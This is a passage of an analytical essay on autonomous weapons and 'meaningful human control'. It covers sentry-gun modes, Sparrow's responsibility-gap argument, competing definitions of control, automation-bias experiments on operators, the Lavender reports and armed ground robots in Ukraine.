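An accidental fight is another risk. GCSP's *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026) explains that such zones exist to prevent incidents, including accidental ones. In 2020 North Korean soldiers hit a South Korean guard post with four heavy machine-gun bullets. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the South fired about 30 rounds back before both sides stopped, and that the North later called the shooting an accident by inexperienced troops. Human control did not prevent the exchange, but the soldiers did stop firing, whereas two automatic guns that each treated incoming fire as an attack might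 have continued.

### A setting that outsiders cannot check

Whether the Super aEgis II needs human permission to fire depends only on its mode. Its South Korean manufacturer, DODAAM, completed it in 2010, with a heavy machine gun and cameras that could supposedly detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight. The original version could detect, warn and shoot by itself. SIPRI reports that potential customers worried it would make mistakes, so DODAAM gave it three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. The second is supervised, and the third has no supervision.

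DODAAM said that all its customers, who reportedly included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had chosen the mode that requires a password. One of its employees told Parkin that such limits were "self-imposed restrictions". StrategyPage identified a faulty gun in the 2020 exchange of fire as a Super aEgis II, in a tower on the DMZ, and said that operators usually fired it remotely. If so, the gun was deployed on the DMZ, where SIPRI had said it was never used.

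Nobody can check these assurances from outside. The turret looks the same in every mode, and its bullets do the same damage. The speed of a shot doesn't reliably show whether a human was involved, because an alert operator can fire quickly and a programmer can add a delay. An inspector could read the software during a visit, but the owner could change the setting afterwards. Video recordings would help an investigation after a death if the army that owned the gun handed them over unedited.

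Velez-Green wants states to agree on methods of verification, and he suggests that defensive guns should stay in one place and have a short range. Outsiders could check both from a photograph, but neither shows whether a person or the software fires the gun. A physical key like the one Samsung described would be more useful if the trigger's only power supply ran through a switch on the operator's desk. An inspector could trace the wire, and a software change could not bypass the switch. The owner could still add a second wire after the inspector left, but that would be easier to find than a changed software setting.

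## Meaningful human control: the proposal and its definitions

Suppose a border gun in its unsupervised mode kills a soldier who was trying to surrender. Somebody ought to answer for the death, but it is not obvious who. The campaign for "meaningful human control" over weapons aims partly to ensure that there is always someone who can answer for a death like this and who had a fair chance to prevent it.

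### Who could stand trial

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not made a mistake. It has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. In outline, he argues:

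1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the people it kills.
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers could neither predict nor control the choice, so it is unfair to blame them unless they were negligent.
3. The commander's orders influence the choice but do not determine it, so it is unfair to blame the commander.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine, because blame implies the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer.
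5. Nobody, then, can fairly bear responsibility for the people such a weapon kills, so it is wrong to use it in war.

Sparrow thinks that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the death and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they can never find a culprit. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find someone responsible, including anti-personnel mines.

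His point about punishment is that an army could lock up or destroy a robot, but this would not satisfy a grieving family unless the robot suffered in a way people could take seriously. If it did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be no better than sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this part of the argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

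### Blaming the commander

Most armies would reply that the commander is responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is accountable for them. Sending out a robot that might shoot the wrong person looks like the same kind of risk.

Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed when he was writing, but thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its targets. A howitzer's fire scatters, whereas armies would buy this weapon because it picks targets well, and the choice belongs less to the officer as the weapon gets better at choosing. He compares the weapon to a child soldier. A child is too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adult who sent the child into battle does not control what the child does there.

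The comparison also helps Sparrow's opponents. Most people would blame an adult who gave a child a rifle, precisely because nobody could control what happened next. Sparrow could answer that the adult is guilty of using a child, not of each killing the child commits. But guilt of that kind may be enough for a court. An officer who sends a robot into a village without knowing how it behaves around civilians is guilty of recklessness, whatever the robot then does.

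The hard case is an officer who took every reasonable care but whose robot still shot prisoners. One such shooting in many years is an accident, which Sparrow allows for, but if they happen often, it is difficult to see how the officer was being careful.

His argument also depends on a machine with something like its own beliefs, desires and values, which no border gun has. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that a weapon's deployment always results from a chain of human decisions, and they infer that a chain of responsibility always exists too.

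That is true, but blame can spread very thinly along the chain. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, the RAF inquiry found eight contributory factors. Programmers had used broad criteria, instructors had taught crews to trust the system, the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, and the crew had followed their rules. Nobody stood trial. Although the software had no desires or values and a crew was at the console, the family of a dead airman had much the same complaint as the families in Sparrow's example. Sparrow anticipated this sort of case when he asked whether a pilot is really responsible for shooting at an icon on a screen if a computer wrongly labelled it as an enemy.

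### Article 36 and the word "meaningful"

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every attack, an obvious remedy, would work for a while, but he doubted that it would last. Battles would speed up until people could no longer decide in time, enemies would attack the radio links, and a country whose weapons needed no approval would have an advantage. He also saw that a person can approve an attack without deciding much.

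Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, took up that last difficulty in April 2013 in a paper on British government policy, also called *Killer Robots*. A minister had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only "a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the software properly assessed the principles of the law.

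Both statements could be true if "human control" means very little. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, even if the weapon does everything else. Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and gave three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners must know enough about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
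- **Action.** A human operator must do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". Article 36 accepted that one attack may hit several objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need "specific timely consideration" of the target, the context and the likely effects. Others soon dropped the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that without them it was unclear whether people should control the weapon, certain of its functions, or each attack.

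Article 36 (2016) later expanded the list, asking for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users; accurate information; "timely human judgement and action"; the potential to intervene in time; and accountability that extends to the people who build and maintain the weapon. It also said explicitly that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control. The crew of the *Vincennes*, who authorised a shot at an airliner that their display had labelled a fighter, came close to this.

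### Two other definitions

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armies already use and asked what control people have over them. Their answer has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the paper, told the UN that testing should take place in a realistic operating environment.

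The best part of this definition is its requirement for testing and training. That requirement would have caught the main problem with Patriot in 2003, which was that operators had never learned that the system misclassified aircraft, although its testers knew. Article 36's 2013 list has no such requirement, though its 2016 list partly makes up for this.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract definition in 2018. They based it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). In that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a machine. The "tracking" condition is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons,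 so that it would behave differently if there were a good reason to. The "tracing" condition is that its acts lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

Liu and Xu credit these two philosophers with the whole idea of meaningful human control in their introduction, but later credit Article 36, which proposed it five years earlier. The philosophers added a direct answer to Sparrow, which is that blaming someone in the chain is no longer unfair if that person understands the weapon and has accepted responsibility for it.

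None of these definitions gives a minimum time to decide. Article 36 comes closest, because it asks for timely judgement and its website describes control as "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". Deliberation takes more than an instant, so this implies a minimum. Horowitz and Scharre require a conscious decision about using the weapon, which an officer could make the day before the attack. The tracking and tracing conditions do not require a human decision during the attack if the designers foresaw the situation well enough.

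### A sentry with an eight-second veto

A hypothetical robot sentry guards a closed border strip. When its software detects a person and labels them an intruder, it alerts an operator and fires after eight seconds unless the operator presses a stop button. If the operator needs two seconds to find the right picture and one second to press the button, five seconds remain to judge the person. If two sentries raise the alarm together, the operator has one second to judge each person. The designers chose the eight-second limit, which is far shorter than the 55 seconds that the guards in the earlier example had to judge the running man.

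This sentry fails Article 36's test because nobody takes a positive action to start the attack. It would fail even if the operator had eight minutes, since doing nothing would still lead to a shot. If the army argued that switching the sentry on was the positive action, months of guard duty would count as one attack. Article 36 objects to this because it fears that armies will stretch the word "attack" until a single decision covers people whom nobody has yet seen.

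The same sentry could meet Horowitz and Scharre's definition. The officer who switched it on may have known that the strip was empty of civilians, understood the software's error rate, and trained the operators properly. The officer would then have made an informed, conscious decision, with the veto as an extra safeguard. The eight seconds matter only if the army relies on the operator to make the attack lawful. If it does, five seconds of grainy video is probably too little information.

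A soldier in the strip who puts his hands up is a test of the tracking condition, because surrender is a strong reason not to shoot. If the software reacts only to a human shape, the operator has to notice the surrender in time. The army could measure how reliably this happens by staging a few hundred intrusions, some with actors surrendering, and counting how often operators stop the gun. The tracing condition requires that someone involved understand the system well enough to answer for it. A 19-year-old who sees a red box marked "intruder" does not, though an engineer or a commander might.

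Small changes to the sentry make the disagreement clearer. The verdicts below are open to argument, because none of the definitions was written with this machine in mind.

| Change to the sentry | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has eight minutes to veto | Still fails | Little difference | More likely to pass |
| It fires only if the operator approves within eight seconds | Passes only if five seconds is enough to judge | Easier to pass | More likely to pass |
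| Same veto, but in a busy street | Still fails | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
| No veto, but the software reliably spares anyone surrendering or wounded | Fails | Could pass in an empty strip | Could pass |

Article 36's definition is suited to keeping a person responsible for each death, and the tracking condition is suited to preventing wrongful deaths. An army could satisfy either one and still fall short on the other. A machine that is very good at avoiding wrongful deaths may still kill somebody whom no person chose to kill. A conscientious operator who has five seconds to decide may approve a wrongful killing.

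The operator's position also makes it hard for a veto to close the responsibility gap. If the sentry kills a man with his hands up, investigators will ask why the operator did not press the button. But it is unfair to blame the operator for missing in five seconds what an investigator spots after replaying the video for an hour. Sparrow makes the same complaint about blaming a commander for a choice that was not really the commander's. Blame ought to depend on how much chance a person had to prevent the killing, so the operator should bear little of it and whoever set the timer should bear a good deal.

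No single number of seconds would suit every weapon, because it takes longer to judge a man carrying a long object at dusk than a tank in an open field. A more sensible rule would be to measure how long trained operators need to get nearly all of the staged cases right, and forbid giving them less time than that when the weapon may fire at people. If the threat is too fast for that, the army would have to justify the weapon on other grounds, such as the certainty that nothing in its path has people inside.

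### Vagueness, old weapons and early decisions

Many people complain that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be law. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless it is refined, but supports a requirement of this kind and proposes a three-factor test. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes that the concept is not yet defined well enough to base regulation on, but that its main elements are a useful starting point.

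Article 36 replies to its critics that it never offered "meaningful" as a finished rule. It says governments have to negotiate what the word means, and would have to do the same for alternatives such as "appropriate" or "effective". This is a fair reply, and the alternatives have not done better. American policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", while according to Hepworth and colleagues the UN's expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

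Even a clear case such as the sentry passes one respectable definition of "meaningful human control" and fails another, so two governments could sign the same promise and, in good faith, deploy opposite versions of the same gun. The laws of war contain other vague terms that people manage to use. Nobody has put a number on "excessive" civilian harm, for example, but most people can recognise a clear case.

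Another complaint is that weapons hardly anyone objects to would fail the test. Horowitz and Scharre argued in Just Security that a definition which rules out "large swathes of weapons" in use for decades must have missed what is new about autonomy. In a case study that the ICRC (2018) published on its blog, an F-16 crew drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound that planners selected in advance. The example raises the question of whether a crew in a cockpit has meaningful control over its bombs, as people usually assume. If the coordinates come from someone else and the bomb steers itself, the crew may do little more than deliver it.

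This is a good reason not to require that the person who releases the weapon also see the target, but a weaker reason to approve of whatever armies already do. Patriot had been in service for almost two decades before it shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, and armies laid anti-personnel mines for more than a century before most countries banned them. Article 36 did consider existing weapons in its 2013 paper, which discussed ship-mounted anti-missile guns and noted that the case for their legality depends on an operator who understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it is on.

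The most serious objection is that people can exercise control earlier, as in the bombing raid, where planners and lawyers may have studied the compound for days. They have far more time than any operator with a veto, and they can limit where a weapon works, for how long and against what. The duty of precaution already applies to them. On this view, if they do their job well, it hardly matters that nobody decides at the last second.

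Early decisions give people time to think, but the information behind them goes out of date. Article 36 argues that, in places of similar complexity, a weapon that covers a larger area or runs for longer is less predictable, and so less under control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change.

A simple model shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that civilians wander into the border strip at random, on average once a week. The chance that at least one of them enters while the gun is on is

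P = 1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the average number of civilians per day, here 1/7, and T is the number of days. If the gun is on for an hour during an attack, P is about 0.6 per cent. Over a day it is 13 per cent, and over a month it is almost 99 per cent. The officer who switches the gun on for an hour can honestly say that the strip is probably empty. An officer who leaves it on for a month has almost certainly exposed a civilian to it.

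However careful the planning, the bombing raid also differs from the sentry in that its planners chose a particular compound. The officer who switches on the sentry chooses only a place and a type of target, and learns later who was there. Limits on place and time are therefore a good substitute for a late decision when the limits are tight and the target is a building, a missile or a vehicle whose users are clearly soldiers, but a poor substitute when a gun waits for whoever comes along.

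### From human control to human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to ask for "meaningful human command" instead of control. They take the phrase from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who suggested that commanders write "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the documents in which patients state in advance what treatment they would accept. Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase differently, tying it to "mission command", a way of running armies that goes back to nineteenth-century Prussia. The commander states the mission's purpose, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

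Hepworth and colleagues think a robot could be one of those subordinates. An operator who has to watch it constantly needs an unbroken radio link, which an enemy can jam. The operator is also slow, and an army that buys an autonomous machine only to supervise its every move has wasted its money. Sparrow predicted that these pressures would push people out of the decision, but Hepworth and colleagues treat them as reasons for a new kind of authority.

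The main example is a story about an unarmed ground robot. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy missiles keep helicopters away, and the commander asks the robot to drive the soldier to a field hospital. The robot offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered track and orders the robot to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only good way round adds 7 per cent. The robot asks for permission, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves this on hearing of it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

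For an ambulance this seems right. Waiting by the fallen tree might have killed the patient, and a human driver would have made the same decision. But the robot went beyond its limit while it was out of contact, and the commander learned of this only partway through the detour, though there was still time to order it back. If the robot had carried a gun and the limit had concerned whom it could shoot, an order that late would not have saved the person it killed. An armed robot needs the opposite rule, which is to keep to its limits more strictly when it loses contact.

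Mission command also works among people partly because an army can put a lieutenant on trial for abusing the freedom it gave him. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and they would hold the military unit as a whole accountable. That might make armies improve their procedures, but it does not obviously satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for each death.

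Part of the disagreement is about how to define control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, then object that this is too restrictive. But Horowitz and Scharre already count testing and training as parts of control, and Article 36 counts limits on area and duration. Much of what the new proposal calls command is control exercised in advance. The substantive change is that a person would no longer have to check the target before the weapon fires. A commander would order the sentry to stop armed intruders and spare anyone who surrenders. Nobody would need eight seconds to consider a veto, because nobody would have one unless the commander asked for it.

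### What the public objects to

Governments might find it easier to agree on a standard if they knew whether people dislike these weapons because a machine kills or because it acts alone. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tried to separate the two objections in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

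| | AI advises | A person stays involved | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people were more comfortable with non-lethal uses than with lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the weapon became more autonomous, and weapons that act alone had the least support in every country. Removing human involvement reduced support more for lethal AI than for non-lethal AI. People seem to object to both killing and automation, and most of all to automated killing.

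The objection is milder than campaigners might hope. The average for the fully autonomous weapon fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The middle of the scale, which runs from 1 to 7, is 4, although the paper at one point gives it as 3.5. The strongest predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society in general. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions, which is close to the dignity argument against Arkin's robot, was almost unrelated to people's overall support for military AI, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

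The survey has limits as a guide to policy. The six uses differ in purpose as well as in lethality and automation, since finding an evacuation route is kinder than jamming a radio, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of lethality or automation. The autonomous weapon was described as a "defense system" that destroyed "enemy units", and Jungherr and colleagues expect that the moral objection would have been more closely linked to people's answers if the question had described an attacking weapon. They did not poll people in Ukraine, Russia, Israel or South Korea, who live closer to such weapons than most. In the lethal examples, a person either received the machine's advice or was absent. The survey did not ask about a gun that fires unless someone stops it, or how many seconds that person should have to do so.

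## Experiments on people who take a machine's advice to fire

The argument over meaningful human control depends partly on what an operator with a few seconds to decide would do. Critics of automated targeting say that such an operator simply approves whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this claim, mostly on students and members of the public.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, or to miss what the machine does not report. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Arguments about whether human approval is a rubber stamp often treat three separate claims as one: that people follow bad advice, that they follow it more when rushed, and that they ignore good advice. There is good evidence that people follow bad advice,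 but much less that they do so more when rushed.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's advice was random.

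The 135 participants in the first experiment changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and reversed their decision about firing in 62 per cent. They were right in 72 per cent of rounds at first, but in only 54 per cent after a disagreement. In a second experiment, 423 people taking part online changed their identification in 67 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. Holbrook and colleagues also found that how human the robot seemed made little difference. People changed their minds 65 per cent of the time even when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

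These rates are alarming for advice no better than a coin toss, but deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it seems. The participants had only glimpsed the images, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. The robot had said that it was programmed to process imagery but could be wrong. Those who changed their minds had initially been less confident (49 out of 100) than those who did not (66), and it can be sensible for an unsure person to defer to a partner who may have seen better. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results do not show that people trusted the robot because it was a machine.

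Participants saw the images only briefly but could take as long as they liked to decide, so this work is not evidence about rushed decisions, though people often cite it as such. Participants still deferred to the robot. A longer decision window may therefore not help much if the operator has nothing further to check.

In an older experiment, participants did have data against which to check the computer's advice. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, had 64 engineering students choose which Tomahawk missile to redirect in flight towards a new target. Each student did this once with only a table of missile data and once with the computer's ranking of the best options added. Half of the students also had intelligence that the computer lacked, which made its top choice wrong. The ranking made students faster but not significantly more accurate, and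 they made more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain timed the decisions but did not test different time limits. The target was already chosen, so the students decided only how to strike it, not whether to.

### Nine countries and a military academy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared human advice with a machine's. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of partly hidden aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either well tested or still in training.

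Participants switched most often when their adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more for an algorithm than for a human. Much of the apparent trust in machines may therefore be ordinary deference to anyone who seems competent.

Reliance on the AI also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent for people with the least, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. That is plausible, but these figures measure reliance rather than error, because they include switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since they had got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing.

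Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds analysed and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures understate the problem because the total includes rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates from the statistical model are about 8 and 18 per cent.

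Eight per cent is far below the figure for Holbrook's participants. The cadets could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory, which probably explains a good part of the gap. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when their adviser was well tested, while testing made little difference to the young civilians.

Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education made the difference. But nobody assigned the training at random, and one group took the test in 2022 and the other in 2025, a period when the public's experience of AI was changing quickly. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice, although the model adjusts for this. They were students answering a survey for a little course credit, which doesn't show how they would behave as officers under fire.

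### When people ignore good advice

In the same experiment, participants rejected correct AI advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of their rounds and civilians in 45 per cent. If that is right, critics of automation who worry about people accepting wrong advice may be focusing on the wrong error.

But the figure may be much too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, so the whole group received advice in roughly 520 easier rounds. Since the advice was random, about half of it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only contradictions in the easier rounds, which should leave about 260, but their total is 516. If the AI agreed with the cadet in the extra rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer was counted as rejecting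 good advice.

Two other studies found signs that people distrust machines' advice. In an experiment summarised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), participants were more willing to approve strikes on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially when many civilians might die. The researchers found no automation bias. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. The field study is weaker evidence, because people who defer to a machine without thinking may not notice.

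Kahn and colleagues also count the *Vincennes* as a case of ignored advice, although Singer used it as an example of too much trust in a computer. They write that the ship's system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Their account fits the Navy's findings better than Singer's does.

### Whether hurry makes it worse

To test whether hurry makes people defer to the machine, an experimenter has to change only the time available, which is difficult.

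Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) came closest to testing how time limits affect reliance on a machine's advice to fire, in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with limits of 2, 5 and 10 seconds, and then saw a facial recognition system's answer. They relied on the system more under time pressure. But the faces disappeared when the time ran out, so a shorter limit also gave participants less information to judge from.

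Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, had 16 people, mostly students, assign missiles to missions within five minutes. In one version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds of asking the computer for help doubled, although the true increase could be from 16 per cent to more than threefold. The participants' plans were not significantly worse. The computer's suggestions were usable but not the best possible, and the top performer under pressure accepted one and improved it by hand. Some participants said afterwards that they had been too rushed to think of asking the computer.

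| Study | People | Time to decide | What changed along with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 | No limit | Time did not vary |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 64 students | Timed, but no varied limit | Time did not vary |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | 10 or 7 seconds | How much of the aircraft was hidden |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | 10 or 7 seconds | How much of the aircraft was hidden |
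| Boussemart and colleagues | 16, mostly students | 5 minutes, or 90 seconds to replan | The orders |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | How long the faces stayed visible |

In the aircraft test, people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but the test cannot separate the effect of the time limit from that of the picture. None of these experiments tested serving soldiers under different time limits while keeping the rest of the task the same.

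Relying more on a machine when rushed can be the right choice. Suppose a guard judges people correctly 90 per cent of the time with 55 seconds to look and 60 per cent of the time with 5 seconds, while the software is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases. When they disagree, the guard should overrule the software with 55 seconds to look and defer to it with only 5. Deferring is automation bias when checking would have given a better answer. An experiment therefore has to measure wrong decisions as well as how often people agree with the machine.

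The experiments also barely cover guns that fire unless somebody stops them. Participants had to give an answer, and doing nothing never launched a missile. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. They also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An operator with a veto might therefore find it easier to let a doubtful shot happen than to order one, but that would need testing.

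### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for how briefly people review a machine's targets comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a journalist's report published in April 2024 for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It said that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. He described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

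The Israeli military disputes this. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes its reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

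The 20-second figure comes from testimony. The report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*. Their first-hand experience makes their accounts serious evidence, but nobody has published a log of how long each check took, and one officer's estimate of his own habits may not describe other units or later months. The military's reply states what analysts must do, which is not evidence of what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. Both could be true if the rules required a proper check and some officers skipped it.

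The 20-second figure concerns air strikes on people whom the software had picked from intelligence data. Even if it is exactly right, the officer's decision window was not like the guard's, because no attacker was running towards a gate and the army could have allowed him much longer. At ten minutes each, 42 officers could check 10,000 targets in about a week of ordinary working hours. If checks were as short as the sources claim, the cause was the number of targets and the army's priorities, rather than the speed of any threat.

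More time would not have helped if the officer still checked only whether the target was a man, because that does not establish that he was a fighter.

### What might help

Training is the most commonly suggested remedy, and the West Point results are encouraging but don't prove that it works. In other professions, experience seems to give only limited protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. A good record can make the problem worse, because people check a reliable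 machine less. Operators should therefore probably train with a machine that sometimes makes convincing mistakes, which the Patriot crews of 2003 never did.

Explanations have had mixed results. In the experiment that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between their trust in human officers and their trust in the AI. This remedies unjustified distrust, but it does not show that people became better at spotting bad advice. An explanation could just as easily make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs prompt people to verify the answer themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

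A forced delay would make the operator think before seeing the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. They suggest trying the same with decisions to kill, or displaying advice only when the operator asks for it. Their own results give some reason to doubt that this would work, since their participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke and still changed it most of the time. A delay also reduces the time left for judgement, and a five-second pause would leave none to judge the drone in the earlier example.

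None of these experiments tested adding a second reviewer, which seems an obvious safeguard. If two cadets each accepted wrong advice 8 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept it in less than 1 per cent of cases. But their mistakes would not be independent if both saw the same misleading picture, which was also the weakness of the second Patriot battery's report in 2003. The second reviewer should at least answer before seeing the first one's answer. Requiring both to agree would also block more good recommendations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them, the two together could block up to 36 per cent.

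Cummings and Guerlain chose the simpler remedy of removing the recommendation. In their next design, the computer would still work out which missiles could reach the new target in time, since doing that by hand for up to 128 missiles would overwhelm anyone, but it would no longer rank them. They were following advice from research on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, who did better with a computer's recommendation than without one when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. The icing researchers concluded that unless a system is perfectly reliable, it should show the situation without recommending a response. On an armed robot, the software would point out a person and what he seems to be carrying, without labelling him an enemy. The operator would be somewhat slower, as the students were without the ranking.

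## Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses armed ground robots on a larger scale than any army before it, so soldiers there now make in combat the decisions that researchers have mostly tested on students. Most Ukrainian ground robots, however, carry supplies or wounded soldiers. The Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 16,676 in June, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground FPV drones launch assault at Russian position* (2026). UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) gives a total of 31,398 for October and describes all of those missions as supply and evacuation runs.

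The number of armed robots is much smaller than the total number of ground robots, and less certain. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 ground robots that year. An official told Asia Times (2026) that contracts for the first half of the year would cover 25,000, twice as many as in all of 2025. In a March BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the manufacturer Tencore, expected demand for about 40,000 in 2026 and thought at least 10 to 15 per cent would carry weapons. That would be at least 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots, though this is one manufacturer's forecast rather than a count of robots in service.

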